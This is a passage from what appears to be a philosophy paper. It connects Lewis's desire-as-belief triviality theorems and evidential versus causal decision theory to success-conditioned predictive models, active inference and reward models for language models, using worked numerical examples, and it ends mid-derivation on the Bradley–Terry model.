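Causal decision theorists use the second formula with dependency hypotheses. The first formula treats taking the mountain road as evidence that the road is clear, which it was when the driver chose it but is not when the model does.

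Giving a model a success label causes a similar error. The mountain road was clear on 58 per cent of the recorded mornings when the driver was on time, compared with 50 per cent overall. A model given the label "on time" will therefore predict actions suited to a road that is slightly more likely to be clear, although the label has no effect on the ice.

### Newcomb's problem in the records

Suppose a model learns from people who faced Newcomb's problem. Half took only the opaque box, and 99 per cent of them got the million. The other half took both boxes, and 1 per cent of them got it. If the user asks for the million, the model will take one box 99 per cent of the time. This looks like evidential decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that one can apply that theory by observing how similar agents fared in the same situation.

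But the model may not be similar to the people in the records. The records are a good guide to what the model will find in the box if the predictor has studied the model as carefully as it studied those people. If the predictor filled the box at random, taking one box just costs a thousand dollars, and an evidential decision theorist who knew this would take both. An evidential decision theorist who had not heard the forecast would also not treat choosing the mountain road as evidence that it was clear. The model's choice of the mountain road is therefore a mistake under both theories, so it is no argument against the evidential one.

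Evidential and causal decision theory disagree when an action is still evidence of a hidden cause after the agent accounts for everything they know about themselves. In the smoking lesion example, discussed in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, while causal decision theory recommends smoking for those who enjoy it. A model trained on medical records and conditioned on good health would tend to choose not to smoke.

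### Learning from the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should learn from the results of its own actions but not from the fact that it took them. A model that opens box 1 should not treat that choice as evidence of where the prize is, but if it finds a frog there, it can infer that the prize is in the other box. It can then open that box next time, provided the prize stays in the same place. This fix requires knowledge of what causes what, or an expert who can tell the model during training what the right action would have been.

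Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that retraining a model on its own actions can have the same effect without an expert. If the model drives to work without the forecast, its success rate on the mountain road in the new records will be 52.5 per cent, and conditioning on success will start to favour the valley. But the model has to arrive late many times to produce these records.

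Retraining also helps with a related problem, in which the model predicts its own later choices badly. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first choice wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on records of people who chose at random. Only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. When conditioned on winning, the model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though after a first diamond it would always choose two more and win. Its first choice is too cautious because it depends on how badly other people played the rest of the game. After one round of retraining it starts with a diamond half the time, and after two rounds, two-thirds of the time. When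 Douglas and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on simple games, they found both this problem and the one with hidden information, and retraining reduced both.

### Optimism about the environment

Some systems predict how the environment will respond as well as what the agent will do. If engineers condition the whole sequence on success, the predicted responses change too. With *s*′ for the situation that follows action *a* in situation *s*, Bayes' theorem gives

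P(s′ | s, a, G) = P(s′ | s, a)·P(G | s, a, s′) / P(G | s, a)

In the first example, the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of paying out, but this rises to 100 per cent given a return of 100. The higher figure correctly describes the successful records but is a very poor forecast of whether the gamble will pay out. Similarly, a driving system that assumes a quick journey may predict that other drivers will give way.

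Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such optimism could be dangerous in self-driving cars. They train one model of the car's behaviour and another of its surroundings, then search for behaviour that works in several possible futures. Their method did better on simulated driving tasks. Yang and colleagues object that the labels describing these futures can still reflect luck that the car cannot reproduce.

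In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) traces the optimism to a common definition of success, in which an outcome with cost *c* counts as a success with probability exp(−*c*). Suppose a safe action always costs 8, while a gamble costs 0 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, for an average of 9. The safe action then succeeds with probability exp(−8), or about 0.0003, and the gamble with probability of about 0.1. If both are equally common to begin with, conditioning on success selects the gamble more than 99 per cent of the time. This happens partly because the definition makes one perfect result count for far more than many fairly good ones.

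Levine's repair keeps the environment's responses as they really are and lets only the actions change. It looks for the way of acting whose results come closest to the successful sequences. This replaces the average of exp(−*c*) with the average cost. The system then chooses the safe action 73 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends the same correction and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

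The correction works only if engineers know how the environment responds. If they estimate this from records shaped by a hidden cause, the error remains. In the records of the two boxes, opening either one was always followed by a prize, so a system that kept those responses fixed would still predict a prize every time.

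## Whether the theorems apply to a model that conditions on success

Luck and hidden causes can make P(G | a) a poor guide to how a model's actions will turn out. The triviality theorems concern the form of the equation between values and credences, so they could apply however well informed the model is. To find out whether they do, we need to match each term in the theorems with something in the model.

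### Matching the terms

| Term in the theorems | Counterpart in the robot that lifts cups |
|---|---|
| P | The probabilities of actions and outcomes that the model has learned from the records |
| A | "The robot holds the cup by the handle", or any other action *a* |
| G | "The attempt succeeds" |
| V(A) | The probability of G given *a*: 0.2 for the rim, 0.5 for the body, 0.9 for the handle |
| Å | No counterpart |

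The values obey Jeffrey's averaging rule because conditional probabilities do. The model outputs actions, so these values are only implicit in it. Dividing the model's prediction under the label "success" by its prediction with the label blank gives P(G | a)/P(G), which is about 2.1 for the handle. Halving every success rate would leave both predictions the same, so they determine the values except for the choice of unit. The model's prediction under the label "failure" would also determine the unit.

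The desire-as-belief thesis requires an entry in the last row of the table, because it equates the value of each action with the unconditional credence in a fixed proposition. The robot has no credence in any proposition such as "holding the cup by the handle is good". Its values are credences in G conditional on the action, as in desire by necessity, which is consistent. The robot does not satisfy the equation that the theorems refute, so it is not a counterexample to them, and they do not rule out its way of valuing actions. Learning *a* leaves P(G | a) unchanged, so Invariance holds, but the next step of Lewis's proof replaces V(a) with P(Å), which cannot be done for the robot because it has no Å.

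The robot's probabilities don't determine which label the engineers enter. If they enter "failure", the same model chooses the rim 70 per cent of the time. So two copies with identical probabilities can act on opposite standards. This fits the version of V(A) = P(G | A) in which G may vary from agent to agent, which a Humean can accept.

When the labels are returns, there is a separate proposition Gᵢ for each total reward *i*. The value in Broome's desire as expectation is then the average return, which was 10 for the gamble and 90 for the safe action in the earlier example. The model has learned everything needed to calculate this value, but a request for a return of 100 uses only P(G₁₀₀ | a), which is 0.1 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action.

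### Supposing success without learning it

Engineers enter the success label before the robot has done anything, so nobody has learned that the attempt will succeed. If the label were evidence, the model would have to conditionalize on G. That would rule out failure, so P(G | a) would be 1 for all three grips, and the model would have no basis for choosing the handle over the rim.

Acting on the label changes the probabilities differently from learning G. The robot now uses the handle 42 per cent of the time instead of 20, but each grip succeeds as often as before. This is Jeffrey conditioning on the choice of grip. Each grip a gets the new probability P(a | G), and the probabilities of everything else given the grip stay the same. P(G) rises from 0.43 to 0.60, whereas learning G would have raised it to 1.

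The success label stays in place while real evidence comes in. Suppose the cup slips, and only 5 per cent of attempts succeed after a slip. The model now predicts an action from the new camera image and the same label, so it favours whatever rescued the cup in those few attempts. If the cup shatters, no attempt can succeed, and P(a | shattered, G) is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. A neural network will still output an action, but the output no longer matches any conditional probability.

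Inside the network, the image and the label are both just inputs. The label is a supposition because of how the engineers use it. They enter "success" however likely the attempt is to succeed, and when they add the attempt to the records, they replace the label with the actual outcome. Luo and colleagues did the same with their critiques.

### Adding a statement that the action is good

The theorems do apply to a model that also has a fixed proposition that serves as Å. Let S be the statement "*a* is good", and suppose engineers want the model's credence in S to equal P(G | a) whatever the model learns. Suppose P(G) = 0.6 and P(G | a) = 0.8, so P(S) must be 0.8.

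If the model learns that the attempt succeeded, P(G | a) becomes 1, and its credence in S must become 1 as well. If it learns that the attempt failed, both must become 0. By conditionalization, these new credences are P(S | G) and P(S | ¬G), so

P(S) = P(S | G)·P(G) + P(S | ¬G)·P(¬G) = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6

But P(S) cannot be both 0.8 and 0.6.

This is Lewis's argument about conditionals, with different numbers. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that the argument generalizes to any claim that the credence in some fixed proposition always equals a given conditional credence.

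There is no contradiction if P(G | a) equals P(G). If that is true of every action, the model is indifferent between them. There is also no contradiction if an action is certain to succeed, because learning that the attempt failed would rule the action out. P(G | a) would then be undefined and put no constraint on S. The same goes for an action that is certain to fail. Lewis excludes these cases by assuming that A has nonzero probability whether or not C, the proposition in the place of G, is true. A language model, or a similar network that chooses from a list, normally gives every option at least a tiny probability under every label. No option is then strictly certain to succeed or fail, so the model avoids the contradiction only if it is indifferent.

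The argument conditionalizes on both G and not-G. Lewis raised the objection that a proposition and its negation might not both be possible evidence, since evidence has to be specific and the negation of something specific isn't specific. He therefore rebuilt his proof to cover any finite list of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which must be true. The robot's records contain such lists. For example, suppose people rate every attempt from 1 to 5, and G is a rating of 5. Learning of any lower rating reduces P(G | a) to 0, so P(S) must equal the overall probability of a 5, whichever action S is about.

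The evidence may also be uncertain, for example if an automatic judge leaves the model only fairly confident that the attempt succeeded. As in Lewis's 1988 proof, P(S) then changes linearly with this confidence but P(G | a) does not, so the two cannot always be equal.

Networks are never exact, so engineers might settle for approximate agreement. Suppose the credence in S may differ from P(G | a) by up to *m*. Then P(S) must be at least 0.8 − *m*. But P(S | ¬G) can be at most *m*, so P(S) can be at most 0.6 + 0.4*m*. Both bounds can hold only if *m* is at least 1/7, an error of about 14 percentage points.

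### A statement that works until the result is known

A more natural choice for S is "the attempt would succeed if the robot did *a*". If the robot picks its action at random, its choice is unrelated to which actions would succeed, and its credence in S is 0.8, the same as P(G | a). The two stay equal if the robot learns that the cup is wet, or how a thousand other attempts turned out, as long as its choice is still random.

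P(G | a) and the credence that *a* would succeed differ once the robot learns the result of the present attempt. Suppose the robot does *a* half the time and otherwise does something with a success rate of 0.4, and that whether one action would succeed is independent of whether the other would. If the attempt succeeds, P(G | a) becomes 1, but the credence that *a* would succeed rises only to 0.93, because the robot may have succeeded with the other action when *a* would have failed. If the attempt fails, P(G | a) becomes 0, but the credence falls only to 0.6, because the robot may have failed with the other action when *a* would have worked. The average of 0.93 and 0.6, weighted by the chances of success and failure, is 0.8, which was the credence before the attempt, so the statement that *a* would succeed leads to no contradiction.

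Williams's consistent causal version of the thesis uses a statement of this kind as Å. Engineers could train one model to estimate both the probability of success given an action and the probability that the action would bring success. They could expect the two to agree before each attempt, but it would be a mistake to require agreement afterwards. If a hidden cause influenced the recorded choices, the two may differ even before the attempt. For the driver who checks the forecast, the probability of arriving on time given the mountain road was 0.95, but the probability that the mountain road would get the driver there on time was 0.525.

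The system could also display "*a* is good: 80 per cent" by calculating P(G | a) afresh whenever someone asks. The displayed number would always be correct, but it would not be a credence in a fixed proposition. Schwarz discusses a similar proposal by Lewis for conditionals. It uses a measure that conditionalizes on whatever a sentence presupposes, so "C if A" gets the credence in C given A. Nolan objects that this fails for the same reasons as earlier proposals, especially when one conditional contains another. Schwarz thinks the proposal is incomplete but safe from the triviality results. The display would also be incomplete, because it gives no rule for a longer statement such as "*a* is good or the cup is cracked".

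### Advantage and the moving zero

P(G) is the average of the success rates, weighted by how often the robot takes each action. It is also the value of the tautology when V(A) = P(G | A). Subtracting it from the value of an action gives Jeffrey's value on the scale that resets the zero:

N(a) = P(G | a) − P(G)

For the rim, body and handle, N is −0.23, 0.07 and 0.47. In reinforcement learning, these numbers are the advantages of the three grips, as long as the only reward is 1 for success, the baseline is the robot's recorded behaviour and no hidden cause influenced the records. Schwarz gives the general formula V(A ∧ B) − V(B) for the value of A on the supposition that B is true, with the zero point moved to the value of B. If A is an action and B is the robot's present situation, the formula gives the advantage of A in that situation.

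One can also rewrite the Bayes formula in terms of N:

P(a | G) = P(a)·(1 + N(a)/P(G))

Conditioning on success therefore makes an action more frequent if its advantage is positive and less frequent if its advantage is negative.

The zero moves in Jeffrey's theory because the agent learns something, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually moves because the agent's behaviour changes. A robot that learns it is holding the cup by the handle must reset N for the handle to 0, and so must a robot that engineers have retrained to use the handle every time. One round of conditioning on success raises the baseline from 0.43 to 0.60, so the advantage of the body grip drops from 0.07 to −0.10, even though this grip still works half the time.

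This helps explain another result in Russell and Hawthorne. Their Good News principle is that if you learn A is good, A should then have a higher value for you than the tautology. They prove that this implies "what is good cannot be true", because once you are certain of A, its value equals that of the tautology. The conclusion is absurd if "good" means objectively good, but quite ordinary if it means having a positive advantage, since an action the robot is already certain to take has an advantage of 0.

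The label "Advantage: positive" in Amin and colleagues' robots can therefore apply to different actions after each round of training, so the engineers relabel the data each time. In the cup example, the body grip would get this label in the first round and lose it in the second. Hájek and Pettit proposed that "good" might be indexical in this way. Lewis complained that this reply is too easy, but his complaint is weaker here because the engineers have a definite rule for applying the label. The label still doesn't satisfy the desire-as-belief equation. In the first round, the body and handle grips both certainly have a positive advantage, but their success rates are 0.5 and 0.9.

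The moving zero can also mislead people who compare advantages across situations. An action that raises the robot's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 has an advantage of 0.3, while an action in another situation that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.9 has an advantage of −0.05. The second action is much more likely to succeed, even though its advantage is lower. Schwarz's advice to keep to one scale throughout an argument applies here too.

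Hidden causes can even give N the opposite sign from an action's real advantage. In the driver's records, the mountain road has a success rate of 0.95 against an average of 0.825, so N is 0.125. If a model chooses between the roads at random without seeing the forecast, the mountain road's success rate is 0.525 against an average of about 0.61, so the road's real advantage is about −0.09.

### Incoherent outputs

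The mapping treats the model's outputs as mutually consistent probabilities, but a trained network's outputs may not be. To be consistent, the prediction with a blank label must be the average of the predictions under "success" and "failure", weighted by P(G) and P(¬G). For the body grip, the predictions are 0.35 under "success" and 0.26 under "failure", so the blank-label prediction must lie between them. If a network gave 0.40 instead, its three predictions would be inconsistent for any value of P(G).

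The theorems assume that P obeys the axioms of probability, so strictly speaking they don't apply to a network whose predictions violate those axioms. This doesn't help the desire-as-belief thesis, which is about rational agents. It does mean that V(a) = P(G | a) describes the network only approximately. If the network's predictions imply different success rates for the same grip, the equation doesn't determine which rate is the grip's value.

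Guidance need not be another source of incoherence, even though it deliberately changes the model's predictions, because raising the success term to a power can still amount to conditioning on an event. For example, P(G | a)² is the probability that the same action would succeed in two independent attempts. Squaring the term therefore replaces G with a stricter event, two successes, and the value of an action is still a conditional probability.

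### Frozen weights

Engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before they put it to use. Lewis's proofs depend on what happens when an agent learns something, so they might seem not to apply to such a network.

The desire-as-belief equation can be true for a single, unchanging set of probabilities. Pruss shows in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality* that any probability space can be extended with a conditional whose probability always equals the conditional probability. So a model that never changed its probabilities could have a suitable S for every action, namely "if the robot does *a*, the attempt succeeds".

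In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz describes an agent of this kind, called Frederic, who wants nothing for its own sake except that things should be as they ought to be. Frederic therefore values A exactly as much as he believes that A ought to be the case. Schwarz agrees with Lewis that the resulting equation cannot hold for every rational credence function, but points out that it can hold for Frederic's. For it to hold, though, Frederic must have a strange opinion.

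For example, suppose Frederic has the robot's probabilities. Let A be the proposition that the robot holds the cup by the handle and succeeds, which has probability 0.18. Since A guarantees success, P(G | A) = 1, and Frederic must be certain that A ought to be the case. But the robot can also succeed in other ways, so P(G | ¬A) = 0.25/0.82, or about 0.30, and this must be his credence that not-A ought to be the case. His credence that A and not-A both ought to be the case is therefore also about 0.30, which contradicts a standard axiom of the logic of obligation. Schwarz tries changing how Frederic values worlds whose norms leave some things optional, but the problem remains. It seems less serious if Å is about what is good instead of what ought to happen, because two alternatives can both be good.

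A network's predictions can change even when its weights are frozen. When a new camera image arrives, the network predicts from that image and the earlier ones together. If training has gone well, the effect is the same as conditionalizing on the image. Someone could also add the result of an attempt to the input and have the network output a probability that *a* was good. The 0.8 and 0.6 argument would then apply to the probabilities before and after the result is added, even though the weights stayed the same.

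Training changes the weights by fitting the model to more records, which need not have the same effect as conditionalization. So even if P(G | a) equals the credence in a separate statement before training, it might not afterwards. V(a) = P(G | a) will still hold, because V is defined by whatever probabilities the training produces.

### Further conditions on desire by necessity

Nissan-Rozen's 2015 result about desire by necessity and three further conditions does not rule out the robot, which satisfies V(a) = P(G | a) while being unsure of success and valuing three grips differently. Unless this counts as a trivial case, the robot must violate at least one of the three conditions.

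According to the Principal Moral Principle, A has a value of *i* on the supposition that A would be good to degree *i*. Bradley and Stefánsson refer readers to Nissan-Rozen's paper for a discussion of this principle. The robot can satisfy it. Let S be the statement that the attempt would succeed with a particular grip, and if S is true, count the grip as good to degree 1. Using that grip is certain to succeed given S, so its value is then 1, and certain to fail given not-S, so its value is then 0. Averaging these values gives V(a) = P(S | a), which is Price's equation.

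A contradiction would follow only if S also had to remain independent of *a* whatever the robot learned. Learning the result of an attempt can break this independence. In the example with random choices, a robot that knows only that it failed has a credence of 0.6 that *a* would have succeeded. If it also supposes that it did *a*, this credence falls to 0.

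## Treating desired outcomes as predicted outcomes in active inference

In *active inference*, an agent expects success from the start, whereas engineers have to tell a goal-conditioned predictor to assume it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed this theory to explain how brains work, and others have since built artificial agents based on it. The agent has a probability distribution over possible observations, with higher probabilities for the ones it prefers, and it chooses actions that it expects to produce them. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, quote Friston and colleagues' definition of preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior".

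In active inference, wanting coffee is like expecting to have it. This differs from the thesis that Lewis attacked because beliefs about whether it would be good to have coffee play no part.

### How the agent ranks its plans

The agent cannot observe the state of the world directly, so it predicts which hidden states *s* and which observations *o* would follow from each plan π. It then scores each plan by its *expected free energy*:

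G(π) = −E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[ln C(o)]

Here q is the agent's ordinary predictions, and C is the distribution that encodes its preferences. E is an average over the observations that q predicts for the plan, and D measures how much one distribution differs from another. The agent is more likely to choose a plan with a lower score.

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain, meaning how much it expects the observations to change its opinion about the hidden state. The second is how well the predicted observations fit its preferences. As an invented example, suppose C gives a probability of 0.9 to having coffee and 0.1 to not having it, with logarithms of −0.11 and −2.30. Making coffee works 80 per cent of the time, and staying in bed leads to coffee 5 per cent of the time. If the agent would learn nothing from either plan, their scores (G) are 0.54 and 2.19. In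 the usual models, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−G), so the agent makes coffee 84 per cent of the time.

If C gave every observation the same probability, the second term would be the same for every plan. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves that an agent with this C acts only to gain information.

One can also rearrange the formula, as *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) does, into a sum of *risk* and *ambiguity*:

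G(π) = D(q(o | π) ‖ C(o)) + E[H(q(o | s))]

Risk is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would still be if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it predicts.

The second form makes an odd feature of C easier to see. Suppose a café is certain to have coffee, while a cupboard at home has a 90 per cent chance of containing some. The café scores 0.11. The cupboard scores 0, because its risk is zero and opening it would settle whether there is coffee inside. The agent therefore slightly prefers the cupboard, although coffee is less likely there. This could be called curiosity, or an attempt to fulfil a forecast in which coffee has only a 90 per cent chance. A vending machine that fails at random one time in ten would score 0.33, because there is no hidden fact to discover, so the agent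 would prefer the café to the machine.

### Why wanting cannot be expecting

Taken literally, the idea that desires are expectations means that V(A) = P(A), with a single credence function on both sides of the theory. This equation fails before the agent has learned anything. A tautology T has a probability of 1, so its value must also be 1. But by the averaging rule,

V(T) = P(A)·V(A) + P(¬A)·V(¬A) = P(A)² + P(¬A)²

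The two squares must therefore add up to 1. If the voter is 70 per cent confident that the department will hire Meane, the squares add up to only 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Since P(¬A) is 1 − P(A), the requirement simplifies to P(A)·(1 − P(A)) = 0, which is true only if P(A) is 0 or 1. A could be any proposition, so the agent must be certain about everything. This is stricter than Lewis's equation, which allowed people to be unsure what would happen as long as they were indifferent to it.

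Any rule that always makes more probable propositions more desirable fails, even if it changes the scale, as V(A) = log P(A) does. If the agent is unsure whether A is true, a tautology is more probable than both A and ¬A, so the rule would make it more desirable than both. But the tautology's value is an average of V(A) and V(¬A), so it cannot be higher than both.

Someone could apply the rule only to fully specific outcomes and work out all other values by averaging. This is consistent, but the agent would then prefer whichever outcomes it thought more likely. Sun and Firestone give a counterexample in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash to prevent it. If they are 80 per cent confident of drinking too much, the rule gives that outcome a higher value than staying sober, which implies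 that they should take more cash. Sun and Firestone add that people who expect a stock-market crash do not usually try to cause one.

### Two distributions instead of one

Working models avoid the collapse by keeping C separate from q. Leaving information aside, the value of a plan is

V(π) = Σ q(o | π)·ln C(o)

This is Jeffrey's averaging rule, with ln C(o) as the value of each outcome. The weights come from q and the values from C, so an agent can be 80 per cent confident of drinking too much while C gives that outcome a probability of only 0.1, and it will then leave the cash at home.

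*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) admits that equating an outcome's utility with the logarithm of its prior probability seems odd at first, but argues that if the two coincide, this way of planning is a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory. For any finite list of outcomes with utilities u(o), we can make them coincide by setting C(o) proportional to exp(u(o)). Then ln C(o) equals u(o) minus a constant, which does not affect the ranking of plans. The voter who enjoys quarrels can therefore have the same q as the first voter and a different C. The formula does not restrict what a rational agent may want, so a Humean can accept it.

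Because of the logarithms, doubling all of an agent's utilities makes good outcomes count for more against information in active inference, whereas it changes nothing in Jeffrey's theory. An agent with doubled utilities would assign C values of about 0.99 to coffee and about 0.01 to no coffee, and would prefer the café to the cupboard.

The mathematics doesn't dictate where modellers put preferences. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that definitions of expected free energy differ in which part of the agent's model they replace with preferences, and describes its own choice as "a convention rather than a consequence of the framework".

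If C matched the agent's predictions for every plan, risk would always be zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Some modellers set C this way on purpose for variables the agent does not care about. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes the result as "liking whatever we predict will happen".

### Stubborn predictions

The dispute over desire concerns a more ambitious theory, *predictive processing*, on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors, either by revising a prediction or by acting to make it true. Some defenders of the theory hope to explain all behaviour in this way, without appealing to desires. Critics reply with the *dark room problem*: a creature that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it.

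The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the worry is misplaced. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions, and that a single state can be both a belief and a desire. Whether a prediction leads to action depends on its *precision*, the weight the brain gives it compared with the evidence against it. A hungry creature that predicts a full stomach with high precision looks for food instead of revising the prediction. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose that a prediction's precision can be innate, or come from habit or from other people. This is meant to account for people such as hunger strikers, whose goals conflict with their bodily needs.

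Colin Klein doubts that desired outcomes can be treated as predicted outcomes. In *What do predictive coders want?*, he credits Wolfgang Schwarz with pointing out an absurd consequence of one version of this idea. If people perceive whatever their best current hypothesis predicts, and act by predicting that they have already reached their goal, they would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it.

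Klein's later paper, *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), draws on Lewis's view that any values can go with any credences. Junker and colleagues summarize the argument using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction can drive action only if it stays fixed despite evidence that the person is thirsty and not drinking. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated should stop acting on it. Building every such exception into the prediction would require an enormous number of conditions, whereas a Humean can simply say that the person no longer wants the water.

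The example works against a theory in which agents store predictions about actions, but it does not show that people need a special way of learning new values. In Jeffrey's terms, the change is doxastic, because the person always preferred health to illness and has now learned that this water causes illness, much as the voter learned about Meane's temper. An agent with separate q and C could change its plan without changing C. Clark could likewise treat good health as the stubborn prediction, but the brain would then need to compare the likely outcomes of different plans, and it is hard to see how it could do that without distinguishing the expected outcomes from the required one.

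Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both that their hand is still by their side and that it should be on the mug. On the single-state theory, they predict that the hand is already on the mug and give little weight to the evidence that it isn't. But people watch their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something knocks it off course. Giving more precision to the prediction means giving less to the evidence, so the same prediction cannot both persist despite the evidence and be corrected by it.

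This is the most damaging objection to the single-state theory, because it concerns ordinary movements and does not depend on any view about what people ultimately value. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain might not distinguish belief from desire, as long as others do. Their clinical examples are less decisive. People with addictions can feel compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, which suggests two mechanisms. But Yon and colleagues say that one produces expectations about pleasure and the other produces expectations about one's own future actions, so a defender of predictive processing could accept both.

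### Curiosity and feeling

Another reply to the dark room problem uses expected free energy. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that a creature trying to reduce its prediction errors in the long term will explore, and so leave the room. But people also seem to want some experiences for their own sake. Sun and Firestone answer that people replay favourite songs, from which they learn very little, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip even though they won't live to use what they learn.

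Sun and Firestone also object to calling the stubborn predictions "optimistic". Being optimistic means expecting what one wants, so an ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation and someone else's a feast with friends. If identifying a person's optimistic predictions requires knowing what that person wants, the theory has not replaced desires. A defender could avoid the word and list the predictions that have high precision. The theory would then no longer assume desires, but the defender would still have to explain why those predictions have high precision for that person.

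Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, look for this explanation in affect, or feeling. Body temperature has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 degrees, so the brain gives any deviation high precision, and the person feels too hot or too cold and acts. They extend this to habits and skills, such as drinking coffee in the morning, which people also maintain as part of who they are. This explains how precision could vary from person to person and from moment to moment. But they define affect as a lack of indifference to one's own existence, and a Humean would say that a state that makes some outcomes matter more than others is already a desire.

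### Whether the preference distribution is a desire

Junker and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a difference between two theories. The theory of stubborn predictions abolishes desires, but the theory of expected free energy keeps them, because it represents preferences separately from beliefs about how the world works. In their example, an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that such an agent has beliefs and desires in the Humean sense.

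Leading proponents of active inference describe it differently. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston as saying that the theory replaces value with prior belief. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) similarly calls preferences "an attribute of an agent's beliefs". But in this literature a "belief" can be any probability distribution, so C can be called a belief without being one in the ordinary sense. The agent that sees only blue makes no mistake by continuing to prefer red, but it would if C were a forecast. *Active Inference* (2026) agrees with Junker and colleagues, saying that the theory "explicitly preserves" the Humean distinction between beliefs and desires.

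An agent's preferences C might follow the same evidence as its beliefs q even if C is stored separately, so separate storage does not show that desires differ from beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. An agent that happened to eat spaghetti more often than other dishes would come to prefer spaghetti, and one that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles.

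The same rule would change the agent that prefers red. Suppose its preference starts as if it had already seen 9 reds and 1 blue, so that C gives red a probability of 0.9. After 8 sightings of blue, the counts are equal and the agent is indifferent. After 100, C gives red a probability of 9/110, or about 0.08, and the agent strongly prefers blue, even though seeing red never led to anything bad. It now wants what it has come to expect, and the two distributions differ only because they started from different counts.

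Junker and colleagues conclude that C needs its own, non-Bayesian learning rule. A fixed C would also preserve the distinction between belief and desire, but then basic preferences could never change. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction, but warned that this would sacrifice some of the hoped-for unity between minds and simpler living things. Viruses, for example, may behave as if they reduced prediction errors, but they do not compare possible futures with a preferred one.

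## Reward models as credences about goodness

In active inference, an agent's preferences are part of its own model. Developers of language models more often put them in a separate network called a *reward model*, which scores answers. They use the scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train it to give better ones. If a score is a credence that an answer is good, this looks like the anti-Humean's picture, in which a belief about goodness determines what the system does. But whether a score is a credence depends on how the developers trained the reward model.

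### Scores from labels and scores from comparisons

The simplest case is a *verifier*, a network that predicts whether an answer is correct. Developers train it on answers that people or programs have already marked as good or bad. The usual training method penalizes the network least, on average, when its predictions match the actual frequency of good answers. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and G for "the answer is good", the verifier estimates P(G | x, y), which is a credence. Networks often give it as log-odds:

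r = log[P(G | x, y) / (1 − P(G | x, y))]

The function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r) turns log-odds back into a probability. A score of 0 means 50 per cent, and a score of 2.2 means 90 per cent.

A *process reward model* scores unfinished answers, for example after each step of a mathematical argument. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats this score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer.

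Stories and advice are harder to mark as right or wrong, so developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. They then fit the scores to the formula

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces it back to Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model. In this model, a one-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

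The comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any prediction. If a poem scores 3 and a computer program scores 1, it does not follow that the poem is better of its kind, or that either of them is good.

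### Can a preference reveal a credence?

On some assumptions, scores fitted to comparisons are still log-odds of goodness, apart from the unknown constant. Suppose that two answers are good with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that whether one is good is independent of whether the other is. Suppose also that people state a preference only when exactly one of the answers is good, and that they always prefer the good one. Then

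P(y₁ preferred) = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Let o₁ and o₂ be the odds p₁/(1 − p₁) and p₂/(1 − p₂). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) gives

P(y₁ preferred) = o₁/(o₁ + o₂) = σ(log o₁ − log o₂)

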